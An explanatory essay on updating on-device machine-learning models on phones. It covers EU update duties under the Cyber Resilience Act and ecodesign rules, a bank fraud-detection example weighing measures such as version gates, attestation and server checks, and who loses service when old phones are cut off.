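A phone that trains its own replacement models could keep changing its model after it stops receiving updates, even offline. But it needs the training software and data before then. The vendor may not be able to ship that data for legal or privacy reasons, and it cannot test every model the phones produce. The phone's owner can still extract the models.

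### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of the Act's other obligations do not apply until 11 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.

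From then, manufacturers will have to support products for at least five years, or for their expected life if that is shorter. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces the duty to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", including through security updates. Under the act's explanatory recitals, these updates should be free and consumer products should be able to install them automatically. Users must still be able to turn automatic updates off, which can leave old models in use.

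The EU's ecodesign rules for smartphones and tablets, Regulation 2023/1670, have applied since 20 June 2025. If a manufacturer provides operating-system updates, it must keep them available free of charge for at least five years after it stops placing a model on the market. Security updates must reach users within four months after the operating system's developer releases them, and updates that add functions within six months. These limits may shorten the longest delays, but four months is far too long when an attacker needs only 14 days.

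Neither regulation states explicitly whether a model update counts as a security update. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a model released to stop a known attack probably does, because it fixes a weakness that attackers can exploit. The recitals support this reading by listing adversarial attacks among AI-specific vulnerabilities, although that passage concerns only high-risk AI systems. A scheduled rotation that doesn't respond to a known attack is harder to classify. A model that only adds abilities is a functionality update, which manufacturers should deliver separately from security fixes where technically feasible.

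The ecodesign deadlines concern operating-system updates. They could therefore cover a model inside the system image, but not one that an ordinary app downloads.

Frequent model updates might also create legal work. According to Orrick, an update that changes a product's intended purpose or significantly alters its security risk can make it a new product in law, which the manufacturer must then assess again. Routine retraining probably would not do this, but a model that accepts a new kind of input might, since the European Union (2024) cites adding an input element to an app as a change that can increase risk.

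The reporting duty may reveal little about attacks on models. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor abused it without the system owner's permission. Fooling the filter on one's own phone would not meet that definition, and the recitals exempt good-faith research. Vendors also cannot report attacks they do not detect.

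### One bank's fraud-detection model

Suppose a bank's app uses an on-device model to spot signs of fraud, such as an unusual typing pattern, before a payment. As in the worked example, 70% of phones update promptly, 20% slowly and 10% never. Of the 36% exposed with weekly releases, about 9 percentage points come from prompt phones, 17 from slow ones and 10 from those that never update.

| Measure | Prompt phones | Slow phones | Never-updated phones | Main cost |
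|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-version gate | Catches the few that are late | Owners update before paying | Blocks payments | Customers' time and access |
| Attestation | Confirms the app's version | Confirms the app's version | Can expose a faked version, but supplies no new model | Development work, and exclusion of phones without Google Play |
| Expiry after 30 days | Almost no effect | Disables many old models | Disables the old model | Customers who are often offline |
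| Server check | Adds protection | Protects until the update | Protects without an update | The bank's computing and customers' privacy |
| Separate delivery | Small gain | Large gain | No effect | Development work and mobile data |
| Switching off | Not needed | Not needed | Removes the model and its protection | Customers with these phones |
| Self-made models | Could help | Could help | Only if already installed | Battery, and fraud records on every phone |
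| EU update duties | Little effect | May shorten delays | May help future phones | Manufacturers |

If the bank refused payments from every phone with an exposed model, an average of 26% of phones would have to update before their next payment, and another 10% would be unable to pay. If delivering models separately meant that slow phones checked for them every 5 days instead of every 60, the 26% would fall to about 12%. The bank could then ask those customers to update, and it could route payments from phones that never update to its server for a second check.

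That combination is better than blocking the last 10%, provided the server can detect the same fraud. The server might miss signs that only the phone can record, such as typing patterns, unless the phone sends them too. If customers with old phones paid as often as everyone else, the server would handle a tenth of all payments.

### Who loses service

The objection to forced updates and cut-offs is that they fall hardest on people with older or cheaper phones and poor connections. These people often have no update to install, because the manufacturer ended support for their phone or never released the update in their country. Acar and colleagues found large differences between countries in Samsung's updates, which supports this objection.

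A reasonable security rule can exclude many phones. Since May 2025, devices with Android 13 or later have needed a security update from the past year to receive Google's strongest Play Integrity verdict. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that this reduced strong verdicts by about 14.5%. Beebom's *Google's New Play Integrity Changes Could Lock Out Banking Apps* warned that banking apps might stop working on phones without recent updates, although Google lets each developer decide whether to block those phones.

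The rule can also exclude the wrong phones. Devices with Android 12 or older can receive the strong verdict without a recent update. A bank that checked only this verdict could reject an Android 13 phone 13 months behind on updates and accept a much older one. Google recommends checking the Android version as well.

Leaving old models in place keeps these customers exposed to fraud, but it harms only those who are successfully attacked, while a cut-off harms everyone in the group. The objection is therefore strong for an essential service such as banking, unless fraud is common or the customer has another practical way to pay. It is much weaker for an optional feature such as a photo effect.

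Developers have milder options than blocking users. Apple advises them to limit access and monitor the user more closely first. Google provides prompts that guide users through repairs, such as updating Google Play services, but the prompts cannot help if no suitable update exists. A bank could give such customers lower payment limits or ask them for another proof of identity.

These customers still face extra steps or lose privacy. If the bank sends only old phones' data to its server, people who cannot afford a new phone reveal more about themselves than those who can. The bank could treat everyone alike by checking all payments on the server, but every customer would then lose some of the privacy that the on-device model provided.
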